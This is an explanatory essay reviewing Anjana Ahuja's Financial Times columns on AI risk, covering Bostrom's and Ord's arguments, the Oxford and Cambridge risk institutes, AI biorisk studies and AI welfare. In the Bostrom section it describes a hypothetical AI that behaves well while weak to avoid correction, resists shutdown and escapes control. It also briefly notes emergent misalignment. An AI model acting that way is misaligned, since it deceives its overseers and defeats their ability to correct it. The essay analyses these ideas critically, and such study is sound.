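# Anjana Ahuja's Financial Times Columns on Existential and Catastrophic AI Risk

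## Anjana Ahuja, her column and the study of existential risk

Anjana Ahuja is a British science journalist who writes a weekly opinion column for the Financial Times on science, health and technology. Since about 2015, she has considered in a few of those columns whether artificial intelligence could cause a worldwide catastrophe or even human extinction. She does not do research on the subject herself. She explains the arguments and experiments of people who study AI risk to mostly lay readers and adds her opinion. The value of the columns therefore depends on both the quality of that research and her interpretation of it.

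### From space physics to the Financial Times

For her doctorate in space physics at Imperial College London, Ahuja studied data on the Sun's magnetic field from the Ulysses probe, according to a short biography, Speakers for Schools' *Anjana Ahuja*. She then became a journalist at The Times, where she wrote features and a weekly science column, and in 2013 she won the prize for best science commentator at the Comment Awards. Her Financial Times author page has no start date for her column there, but her pieces on the dangers of AI go back to about 2015.

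She has also co-written two books. *Selected* (2010), with the psychologist Mark van Vugt, is about the evolution of human leadership. *Spike* (2021), with Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical research charity Wellcome, is an insider's account of the Covid-19 pandemic and was shortlisted for the 2022 Orwell Prize for Political Writing. ESWI, a European group of influenza scientists, counts her among the first journalists to cover the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, in the first days of January 2020. When warnings of extinction from AI reached the front pages in 2023, she had already spent a long time writing about a real global disaster that had until recently worried mainly specialists.

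In late 2025 Ahuja described how she works to The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper. She writes for an intelligent Financial Times reader who may not be a scientist but can follow a clear explanation. She looks for stories with global relevance and some novelty. She opens with something startling or intriguing, then tells a story without jargon, introducing the facts gradually. This is a sensible approach for a short column, but it means that when she writes about an AI study, the most alarming finding is likely to come near the top, and the qualifications further down, if there is room for them.

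Her other habits counteract that. She told the paper that "when writing an opinion, you should always imagine your worst critic" and work out how to answer that critic's argument. She corrects errors of fact but accepts disagreement with her opinions as part of the job. During the pandemic she had to decide which papers deserved attention before other scientists had reviewed them, and she dealt with the uncertainty by telling readers that her understanding might change. The same problem arises with AI research, much of which also appears before peer review.

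Ahuja's own example of changing her mind is the sugar tax. She once opposed it in a column, from what she calls a libertarian angle, because she disliked anyone telling her what to eat. She would probably support it now, because she has learned more about ultra-processed food and the commercial pressures on people's health, and has realized that many people lack the fresh food, steady income or time she had assumed in her earlier argument. She can name her old position, her new one and the reason for the switch. It is fair to look for all three in her AI columns before concluding that her view has changed, rather than relying on a later column sounding more worried than an earlier one.

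### How much of the column is about AI

Ahuja also told The Oxford Blue, "I try not to write about AI three weeks in a row," which suggests that the subject offers her more material than she wants to use. She seems to have kept to this rule easily in her recent work.

QOSHE's *Anjana Ahuja*, an online index of her columns, has 47 entries from 8 January 2025 to 25 February 2026. Three of them, about 6 per cent, have AI or ChatGPT in the title:

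- "Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?" (11 June 2025), on AI models as rivals to the world's top mathematicians
- "How AI models can optimise for malice" (3 September 2025), on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly in general
- "What happens if AI data centres slip the 'surly bonds of earth'?" (18 December 2025), on putting computing infrastructure in space

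These columns appeared at least twelve weeks apart. Judging by titles and subtitles, only the September column is about an AI system behaving dangerously, while at least seven columns deal with how Elon Musk or the American government treats science. The rest cover subjects such as coffee varieties, sinking cities, chimpanzees and the semicolon.

Three in 47 is best taken as a minimum. The index looks complete at least from 8 January to 24 May 2025, when its entries match the sixteen on Ahuja's author page at the Financial Times, but a title does not reveal everything that a column discusses. "For scientists, the right questions are often the hardest" (20 November 2025), about a Harvard course built on unsolved problems, does not mention AI in its title or subtitle, yet Ahuja said when describing the column that it raised the question of how to train scientists in the age of AI. The choice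 of dates also affects the count. Starting eight weeks earlier would have included "Should we be fretting over AI's feelings?" (13 November 2024), which is about whether machines might have experiences that matter morally.

Even after a generous correction, AI would be an occasional subject of the columns and AI catastrophe a rare one. This makes it harder to infer a change in Ahuja's beliefs from the columns. When two pieces on the same danger appear months apart, a difference in tone may come only from the news that prompted each of them.

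### What the terms mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The second half of the definition covers disasters that humanity survives. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if it killed relatively few people.

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Researchers have not agreed on how large the harm must be. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to the UK Parliament by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, reports that the main works on the subject describe it as the loss of at least a tenth of the human population or, on lower thresholds, more than 10 million deaths. A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million people.

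A pandemic that killed one person in ten would cause more deaths than any disaster in recorded history, but it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. More than 7 billion people would survive, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-2010s, and they could rebuild because most of their farmland, machinery and knowledge would be intact. The catastrophe would be existential if the disease killed everybody or left a remnant too small and scattered ever to recover. Avin and colleagues class the Black Death as a global catastrophe.

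The two kinds of risk also differ in the evidence available. Historians can study past plagues. By definition, humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the odds by counting past cases. Avin and colleagues reply that other species have died out, which makes human extinction plausible, and that any response has to come before the loss. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe is. To judge that, researchers have to rely on theoretical argument, expert opinion or smaller failures that might grow into large ones.

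Avin and colleagues also recommend splitting any extreme risk into a system that people depend on for survival, a mechanism that spreads the damage across the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. With an infectious disease, the system is the human body, the mechanism is travel and contact, and the failure might be that doctors notice the outbreak too late. The scheme is a useful check on alarming reports about AI. A laboratory experiment in which a model misbehaves may show that something can go wrong, but a claim that this could lead to catastrophe also needs an explanation of how the harm would spread and why nobody would stop it.

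Three more terms are specific to AI. *Superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that does not is *misaligned*. *Misuse* is harm that people do with an AI system. A system that does exactly what its user asks can still help a terrorist, so misuse and misalignment need different remedies.

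### The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Martin Rees made the arguments for taking extinction seriously that are the background to Ahuja's early columns. Bostrom and Ord were at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge.

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, started the Oxford institute in 2005. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) traces its funding to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million. A small part of that gift was enough to employ a few people for three years. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human minds and bodies. They moved towards AI in the early 2010s as machine learning began to advance again. Bostrom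 was then writing a book on catastrophic risks in general, but its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Ord, one of his first recruits, published *The Precipice*, a survey of the dangers facing humanity, in March 2020.

The institute produced experimental work as well as philosophy. After periods there, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers of large language models still rely on it. Owain Evans, another researcher at the institute, helped build a widely used test of whether models give truthful answers. He was later one of the scientists who reported emergent misalignment, the subject of Ahuja's September 2025 column.

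Relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, deteriorated over several years. In late 2020 the university stopped the institute from hiring. Staff complained of bureaucracy, and one administrator calculated that it had taken 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account. The institute was also partly at fault. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was likely to release a racist email he had sent to an online discussion group in 1996, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

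Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. In its public statement, Oxford mentioned only a regular review of how it organises research. Ough relies heavily on former staff, and the university answered his detailed questions with the same statement, so his account mostly lacks the faculty's side of the quarrel.

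He does include a critic of the research itself, Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, who told him that a good part of its output was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She mainly objected to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, disease and climate, when the same institutions and pressures may be raising all of them. Defenders of the institute usually reply that addressing these shared causes is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small group.

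The Cambridge centre is closer to Cremer's view, at least in its evidence to Parliament, where Avin and colleagues call a focus on individual hazards "dangerously simplistic". Rees, then the Astronomer Royal, set up the centre in November 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page, the centre aims to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. This aim is broader than the centre's name implies, since a civilisation could collapse and later recover. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, and the staff grew to fourteen, working on biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

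The two institutes also jointly organised the workshop behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on misuse that urged researchers to think about possible harm before publishing. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the national assessment of university research, credits the report with changing practice at OpenAI, which held back some of its results in early 2019. The company did delay publication, but Cambridge wrote the case study to demonstrate its own influence, so it may overstate the report's role.

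Since 2023 the Cambridge centre has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres for research on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, funded a five-year post for a new director. Its grant record, *University of Cambridge*, names the historian Matthew Connelly as director from July 2023. He has since left the role, and S. M. Amadae is now director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff page, *Professor S. M. Amadae*. The centre was still recruiting in April 2026, when the University of Cambridge's job advertisement *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) invited applications for a publicly funded project to give civil servants and other public servants easier access to research.

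## 2015 to 2022: the early columns and the case for extinction risk

Ahuja's early writing on AI treats a takeover by machines as possible but remote, and gives more space to problems that were already visible. The best evidence is an August 2017 Financial Times column, probably hers, and a book review she signed in the New Statesman in October 2018. Neither mentions Bostrom, and Ord's book had not yet come out. Rees is the subject of the review, though she disagrees with him on several points. Bostrom's and Ord's arguments can help in judging what she wrote, but there is no sign that she relied on them.

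### A flight recorder for robots

The 2017 column is available as a reprint, the Financial Times' *Robot behaviour demands a black box to determine intent* (2017), which has no byline. Ahuja probably wrote it, because its last line describes the writer as "a science commentator", which is her title on her Financial Times author page. Robohub, a robotics website, linked to the column on 2 August 2017 under a different headline, *Robot behaviour is creeping beyond our control*.

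The column is about people's poor understanding of how machines turn inputs into outputs. The developers of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best human player at the board game Go, admitted they could not have predicted its winning moves. Algorithms were also influencing who got a loan, a job interview or parole. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford researcher in data ethics, warned that recruitment software trained on skewed data would filter out suitable women in their early thirties, like her. Ahuja welcomed a European data protection law, due in May 2018, that would let people contest fully automated decisions with serious consequences.

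The column recommends that robots carry an "ethical black box", an idea from the roboticist Alan Winfield. According to the University of Oxford's *New research paper puts the case for an 'ethical black box'*, the device would work like an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously recording a robot's sensor readings and internal state. If a driverless car hit a pedestrian, investigators could use the recording to reconstruct the decisions that led to the collision.

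The column also cites work presented at a conference in Surrey that July. In *Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) reported that even designers struggle to understand their own robots just by watching them. People did better when the robot showed its decisions on a screen or spoke them aloud. This works for a robot whose programmers have written its plan as a series of readable steps. AlphaGo relied on millions of numerical settings that it had learned in training, and an investigator could not learn from a recording of those why it chose a move. A black box preserves evidence after an accident, but it does not provide all the understanding that Ahuja calls for. It was also slow to become a product. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield wrote that he was just starting to write the software.

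Ahuja discusses "the singularity", the theoretical point at which AI surpasses its creators and escapes their control, only at the end of the column. She writes that machines "could conceivably" come to shape the future on their own terms. This would require only a lack of human oversight, not malice, as programs began to do things that people could no longer predict, understand or control. She gives no date or probability and adds the qualifier "should it materialise".

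The column's argument is weak where it moves from unpredictability to loss of control. AlphaGo's moves surprised its developers, but they knew it was trying to win. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can't guess the next move but can be fairly sure of losing. An unpredictable system becomes dangerous if it is working towards something people do not want and can resist their attempts to stop it. The column does not explain why a system would have such a goal or be able to resist.

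Its other example, that Facebook's chatbots were shut down after inventing their own language, is misleading. Later that month, Manzie, Oetomo and Tan (2017) explained in *Three ways we're 'making friends' with robots* that the programmers had left out a rule requiring English, so the bots drifted into a shorthand. The true story is less sinister but better illustrates the alignment problem, because the bots followed the rules they had without doing what the developers wanted.

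Winfield did not share the column's closing worry. Three years earlier, in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) had compared it to worrying about the misuse of faster-than-light travel. He argued that people who hear enough nightmare scenarios forget to ask whether the technology is likely at all, and neglect climate change and bioterrorism. The column presents him only as a supporter of black boxes and does not mention his disagreement.

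### Why a capable machine might escape control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tries to supply the steps that the column leaves out. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning and at finding effective means to an end, and he argues that almost any level of this skill could be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a brilliant system whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Such a system might fully understand that people find this goal absurd and still not share their values.

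He then argues that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to act. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping that goal unchanged, improving its abilities and acquiring resources. The paper-clip maker could endanger people without hating them, because it has a use for the metal and energy they need and would make fewer paper clips if they turned it off.

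A system like this would have good reason to behave well while it was weak, because its developers could still correct or delete it. Passing their tests would be weak evidence of what it would do once it was strong enough to win. If it could also improve its own design quickly, the developers might have very little time between the first warning and the loss of control.

The book brought this argument to a wide audience. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) explained Bostrom's claim that AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Ahuja's own newspaper, the Financial Times, ran *Twelve ways the world could end*, about a list of extreme risks drawn up by Bostrom's institute and the Global Challenges Foundation. John Thornhill profiled Bostrom for the newspaper in 2016. An Oxford colleague who did not want to criticise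 Bostrom publicly told Thornhill that runaway superintelligence would not be among his own top ten existential threats.

The newspaper also published an outright rejection of the idea, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He put the end of humanity through AI on a par with the arrival of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, and argued that computers understand nothing and lack even the intelligence of a mouse. This doesn't really answer Bostrom, whose argument requires only that a machine be good at reaching its goals. A machine can do that without any understanding in Floridi's sense, as AlphaGo did when it beat the best human Go players.

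A better objection is that Bostrom's argument has many steps. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) credits the book with making AI safety a serious subject but objects that a lot would have to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for catastrophe to happen. If the argument has five independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 17 per cent chance. That is a good reason to distrust anybody who is certain of doom, but a 17 per cent chance of extinction would still be terrible.

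The individual steps are also open to question. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a dangerous combination is possible, but it does not follow that developers would build one. The reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown apply most clearly to a system that pursues one goal without limit over a long period, and much less to a program that answers a question and stops. Bostrom had to argue from theory because no system in 2014 was capable enough to test his claims properly.

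### Rees, Ahuja and carelessness

Rees worries more about people than about machines with goals of their own. He argues that technology is giving small groups, or even individuals, a power to do harm that only states once had. In his essay *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*, he warned that misapplied technology could deal society "shattering blows", while people in rich countries fret about plane crashes and traces of carcinogens in food. The cause could be malice or a mistake, and when a pathogen is involved he calls these bioterror and bioerror.

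Rees's argument depends on a large number of people being able to cause a disaster. If 100,000 people could make a dangerous virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing it, on purpose or by accident, the chance of at least one release within ten years would be about 63 per cent, even though nearly all of them were careful and sane. The figure of 100,000 is doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to spread anthrax caused no known deaths. The argument gets stronger as the necessary skill becomes easier to acquire, and AI could contribute to that as a tool, even if it never escaped human control.

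Ahuja (2018) set out this case in *Reasons to be cheerless*, her review of Rees's book *On the Future*. She quoted his line that "the global village will have its village idiots and they'll have global range". She also reported that in 2003 he had given a 50 per cent chance that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would kill a million people by 2020, and that the psychologist Steven Pinker had bet him $200 against it. She wrote that in two years we would learn who was right. Covid-19 had killed more than a million people by the end of September 2020, but the forecast is hard to score because investigators have not settled whether the virus came from a laboratory.

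AI has a small part in the review. Ahuja introduces it by joking that, "who knows", it may even put us under the "titanium jackboot" of robotic overlords. Climate change gets three paragraphs and much firmer language. She thinks even very unlikely disasters deserve some attention. She puts the odds of a particle physics experiment destroying the planet on a par with the sun not rising tomorrow, but says "it still behoves us to contemplate them". She doesn't say whether the odds of an AI takeover are similarly low.

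Two of Rees's views bother her. He wants nations to give more power to international bodies, which she calls "surprisingly naive" when populist movements are turning against such institutions. She also finds him oddly calm about superintelligent machines replacing humanity, as he even sees cause for optimism in what they might achieve. Other reviewers liked the book's tone. Cornwell (2018), in *Financial Times reviews 'On The Future'*, praised its "lightness of touch", and Whipple (2018), in *Sunday Times reviews 'On The Future'*, thought that Rees had mellowed from a doom-monger to a milder pessimist. Ahuja concluded that Rees could list the ways humanity might end so cheerfully because he had no special affection for it.

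This is a disagreement about what would count as a catastrophe. If only the survival of intelligent life matters, a flourishing civilisation of machines might be an acceptable successor to humanity. Ahuja's reaction makes sense if human beings matter in themselves, or if nobody can be sure that the machines would have lives worth living.

She ends by suggesting that the greatest danger "might not be killer robots or bioterrorism, but carelessness". The 2017 column had likewise blamed a lack of human oversight. Her focus on carelessness is close to Rees's concern about error, and it makes the problem sound manageable through better records, sensible laws and thinking further ahead. Bostrom's argument is more troubling because even careful developers could fail if nobody knows how to give a powerful system the right goal.

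### What Ord's numbers mean

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) tried to estimate how large the risks are. He argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom since the first atomic test in 1945. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine, out of radio contact and under attack by American depth charges, prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On most submarines their agreement would have been enough to fire, but the flotilla commander happened to be aboard and refused. Ord argues that humanity can't rely on this kind of luck, or on trial and error, when a single failure would be permanent.

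His estimates cover only existential catastrophes, so a new dark age that eventually ended would not count. He gives these rough odds over the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
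| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

The total, 1 in 6, is the risk of one round of Russian roulette. It assumes some effort to reduce the danger. Ord would put it at 1 in 3 without that effort, according to *The Precipice book review* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The same post calls the 1 in 6 a probability of extinction, a common mistake, since Ord's figure also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

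Ord's figures are degrees of belief rather than frequencies, because there are no past cases to count. He says each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 1 in 30 to 1 in 3.

He reaches 1 in 10 for AI in two stages. He uses surveys of AI researchers to put the chance that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century at roughly 1 in 2. If that happens, he thinks we shouldn't be shocked if the machines ended up in control of the future, because aligning them looks so hard. A 1 in 5 chance of disaster at this second stage would give his figure. The second stage has much weaker evidence than the first, because it depends largely on a judgement about arguments like Bostrom's.

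Critics can fairly object that this makes the figures subjective. Raines (2020) reviewed the book in *How to avoid extinction*, under a line calling it "one man's calculation". Another well-informed person could put the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000, and no data would settle the dispute. Readers can also put too much trust in precise-looking fractions once other people quote them without the caveats.

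Ord replies that avoiding numbers would be worse, because one reader may take a phrase such as "grave risk" to mean 1 per cent and another 50 per cent. He also rejects the usual sceptical method of starting with a tiny probability and raising it only when hard evidence arrives. He prefers to start with an overall impression and adjust it. The two methods would converge with plenty of evidence, but for AI in 2020 the answer depended largely on the starting point.

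Ord's defence of using numbers is convincing, but his starting point is less so. The philosopher Robert Sparrow observes in *Defending the Far Future* (Australian Book Review, 2020) that people are bad at thinking about small risks of disaster. Ord takes this as a reason to worry that society neglects them, but it is also a reason to doubt anybody's overall impression, including his. Surveys offer only a loose check. Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for The Spectator, reported that AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1 in 20, which is within Ord's margin of error but is also based on impressions.

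The case for action doesn't depend on the exact figure. Ord estimates that the world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, less than it spends on ice cream, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Even if he has overstated the total risk tenfold, a 1 in 60 chance of existential catastrophe would justify a much larger budget, provided the money could reduce that risk.

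The Financial Times reviewed *The Precipice* under the headline "How to save the human race from extinction", but there is no evidence that Ahuja wrote the review. Ord considers unaligned AI a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas Ahuja, in her piece on Rees, joked about unaligned AI and wrote at length about climate change. The two positions are compatible because Ord's table leaves out harms from which humanity could recover. Those would include most of the malaria, flooding and heatwaves that she described in 2018.

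## 2023 and 2024: extinction warnings, misuse and machine feelings

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about six months the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of extinction. Two Financial Times columns by Ahuja, and a third that is probably hers, show how she wrote about AI in this period. Two of the three are about people using AI to produce false science, and the other is about whether machines might have feelings. None includes an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

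### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which made it easy for people with different fears to sign but left unclear what they had agreed on.

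One signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, didn't believe that AI threatened extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he thought the risk was similar to that from pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no reason to panic, and that he had read the statement as saying so. He meant to endorse a warning about a global catastrophic risk, but the headlines reported an existential one.

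Other critics thought the warning misidentified the source of the danger. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. This is a good argument about past inventions, which could not make plans, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who worries that nobody would control the system.

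In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. None of the three columns mentions the summit or the statement, but Ahuja published dozens of other pieces in these two years, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thought of either.

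### Chatbots and false science

The Financial Times' *Generative AI is sowing the seeds of doubt in serious science* has no byline but, like the 2017 column on robots, describes its writer as "a science commentator". Its references to current news date it to about the end of February 2023, three months before the extinction statement. It calls chatbots "purveyors of plausibility" because they learn from online text that is partly false and write fluently whether or not their answers are right. Meta withdrew Galactica, a text generator for scientists, after three days. Galactica had produced a history of bears in space and, more insidiously, credited real researchers with papers that did not exist.

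Ahuja warns that such inventions could enter the scientific literature as fake citations. People who want to discredit vaccines or climate science could also generate as much official-sounding pseudoscience as they liked. Future models would then learn from the false material online and produce more of it.

One possible defence was DetectGPT, a Stanford University tool for recognising machine-written text. It measures the probability a language model assigns to a passage, then changes some of the wording and measures again. Models tend to produce text they rate as probable, so rewording a model's own text usually lowers its probability, while rewording human writing may raise or lower it. Ahuja reports that DetectGPT was right 95 per cent of the time in early tests, but that the results had not yet been peer-reviewed, the tool worked less well on some models, and a few human edits could defeat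 it.

Those are sensible caveats, but the 95 per cent is misleading. In the researchers' best-known result, DetectGPT compared one machine-written and one human-written news article, and rated the machine's as more suspicious about 95 per cent of the time. This is easier than judging a single article correctly. Even if a tool did judge 95 per cent of papers correctly, a journal that received 100 fake papers among 10,000 submissions would catch 95 of the fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones.

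Ahuja returned to the subject in May 2024, in a column reposted as *The Epidemic of Bogus Science*. The publisher Wiley had just announced that it was closing 19 journals, some linked to large-scale fraud, and had reportedly retracted more than 11,000 papers in two years. Brokers sell authorship of papers to academics who need publications for jobs and promotion. Many of the papers come from "paper mills", which often use AI to write them in bulk and submit them to several journals at once.

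Some early fakes were easy to spot because software that swapped words for synonyms, to get past plagiarism checks, had turned breast cancer into "bosom peril" and artificial intelligence into "counterfeit consciousness". Ahuja warns that AI is now writing more convincing papers. Nick Wise, a Cambridge engineering researcher who tracks the brokers, told her he suspected that most fraud goes undetected.

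At the end of the column, she calls the integrity of science "an existential matter". She takes the idea from the physicist Alan Sokal, who wrote in 2008 that clear thinking and respect for evidence were vital to human survival. Fake papers could make a catastrophe harder to prevent, though they are not an existential risk in the strict sense. Doctors facing a new disease, for example, would lose time if they couldn't trust the published trials. Ahuja similarly argues that humanity must not lose trust in science while it still has climate change, pandemics and AI to deal with.

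### AI and biological weapons

Neither column discusses biological weapons, the form of misuse that experts most often associate with mass death. Ahuja had described the danger in her 2018 review of Rees, and it underlies Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Chatbots made the danger more urgent because they might give expert help to people who could not otherwise get it.

The first experiments were mildly reassuring. RAND, an American research organisation, asked small teams to plan a fictional biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave research tasks to 100 biologists and biology students and let half the participants use GPT-4. It raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but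 neither gain was statistically significant.

In a March 2024 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) warned against treating these results as conclusive. The experiments covered only parts of the problem, such as finding information or making a plan. They were also small, and with 25 people in each group, OpenAI could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, took the opposite view. Many safety assessments assume that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from experience rather than written instructions. The paper disputes this, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make explosives. It also reports that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate technical guidance in conversation. Those conversations show that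 the models had relevant knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it successfully.

A randomised laboratory trial tested that more directly. *Bio hazards*, a 2026 article, reports that the 153 participants, who had little or no experience, did not perform significantly better with AI help. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had strengthened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help such people develop a weapon. Those precautions are compatible with the trial's result, since a company can reasonably guard against a danger that nobody has demonstrated, especially when a mistake could kill millions.

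Experts still disagreed in 2026. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends a lot on whom the tools help most. A typical American mass shooter has no special expertise or resources, so a model useful only to trained biologists would make little difference to him. The trial with beginners is reassuring about people like him, but it doesn't cover a trained and well-funded group like Aum Shinrikyo. AI would be more dangerous if it helped such a group correct its mistakes.

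The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because developers soon replace the models that each experiment tests. In September 2026, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* reported that companies were scrambling to reduce the risk as their models became better at biology. The studies so far give no good reason to think that chatbots have enabled beginners to make biological weapons, but they can't rule it out for the newest models.

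### Whether machines could be harmed

In *Should we be fretting over AI's feelings?*, published on 13 November 2024, Ahuja turns to what people might do to AI. The Straits Times reprinted the column the next day. She begins by noting that people usually discuss machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity. Her two examples are a robot army that turns on its creators, and autonomous systems that quietly run government and business until they calculate that the world would work better without humans in the loop.

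She adds that philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether machines could be bored or harmed. Anthropic had appointed an AI welfare researcher that September to examine, among other things, whether its systems were getting closer to consciousness or agency and whether their welfare mattered. The week before the column, an international group had published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report on the same question. Kyle Fish, the researcher Anthropic hired, was also one of the report's authors, so the two events were less independent than they appear in the column.

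Ahuja sees a paradox in companies racing to build systems that are more intelligent and more like us while worrying that the systems will become "too intelligent and too like us". The goal and the worry are logically compatible, since a company might want a machine with human abilities but not human feelings or ambitions. But nobody knows whether the abilities can be separated from the feelings and ambitions. Scientists don't fully understand how consciousness arises in brains, so they can't be sure that it will never arise in a machine. Ahuja finds it remarkable that companies face so little external oversight while they take this risk.

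The report came from researchers at Eleos AI, a think-tank on AI sentience and wellbeing, and from academics including the philosophers David Chalmers and Jonathan Birch. Their main argument starts from the moral premise that a conscious being's interests matter. They then argue that certain ways of processing information may be enough for consciousness. One candidate is a "global workspace", which makes selected information available to many parts of a system at once. AI systems may soon have such features, so the researchers see a realistic possibility that some will be conscious. They do not claim that any AI system already is.

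A second argument, which Ahuja mentions only in passing, is about agency. A system might matter morally if it could set goals, make long-term plans and reflect on its own reasons, even if it felt nothing. This argument is more controversial, because many philosophers think that nothing can be good or bad for a being without feelings. Since neither argument is certain, the authors recommend modest precautions. Ahuja reports that they want companies to take AI welfare seriously, scientists to look for ways to investigate it, and policymakers to start considering it, perhaps through citizens' assemblies.

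The authors compare AI with animals, whose suffering people have often ignored. Crabs, lobsters and octopuses gained recognition under British animal welfare law only in 2022, partly thanks to Birch's work. Intuition can lead people to see human traits where there are none, and also to deny traits that are there.

The most obvious objection is that a chatbot's talk of feelings is no evidence that it has them. Chatbots learn from text written by people who have feelings, so they would produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not they felt any. Developers also shape these descriptions in training. Ahuja notes that Anthropic uses "character training" to give its model traits such as thoughtfulness. She also notes that Google fired an engineer in 2022 after he said its chatbot showed signs of sentience.

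The report largely accepts this objection and recommends looking at how a system works inside as well as at what it says. The objection shows that a system's words are unreliable evidence, but not that the system feels nothing. If a parrot has learned to say "I'm in pain" from its owner, the words are no evidence of its condition, but it may still be in pain. This is a good reply, but with a parrot we have other evidence, because it has a nervous system related to ours and reacts to injury. We lack that evidence for a language model, so whether it feels anything depends almost entirely on whether the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.

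Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Ahuja that real artificial consciousness was "unlikely, but not impossible", because he thinks our sense of self depends on our biology. If he is wrong, he said, creating it would be an "ethical catastrophe", with new forms of suffering "at industrial scale". He concluded that nobody should try to build a conscious machine.

Ahuja is more worried that companies with few checks on them could use the illusion of consciousness to deceive huge numbers of people into caring for machines that cannot care back, at the expense of relationships that matter. She writes that, going by her "flawed human intuition", she worries less about AI gaining the capacity to feel than about "human minds losing the capacity to care". The fear is reasonable where lonely people and commercial chatbots are concerned, but she gives no evidence that people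 have a fixed amount of compassion, and those who worry about lobsters do not obviously care less about their friends.

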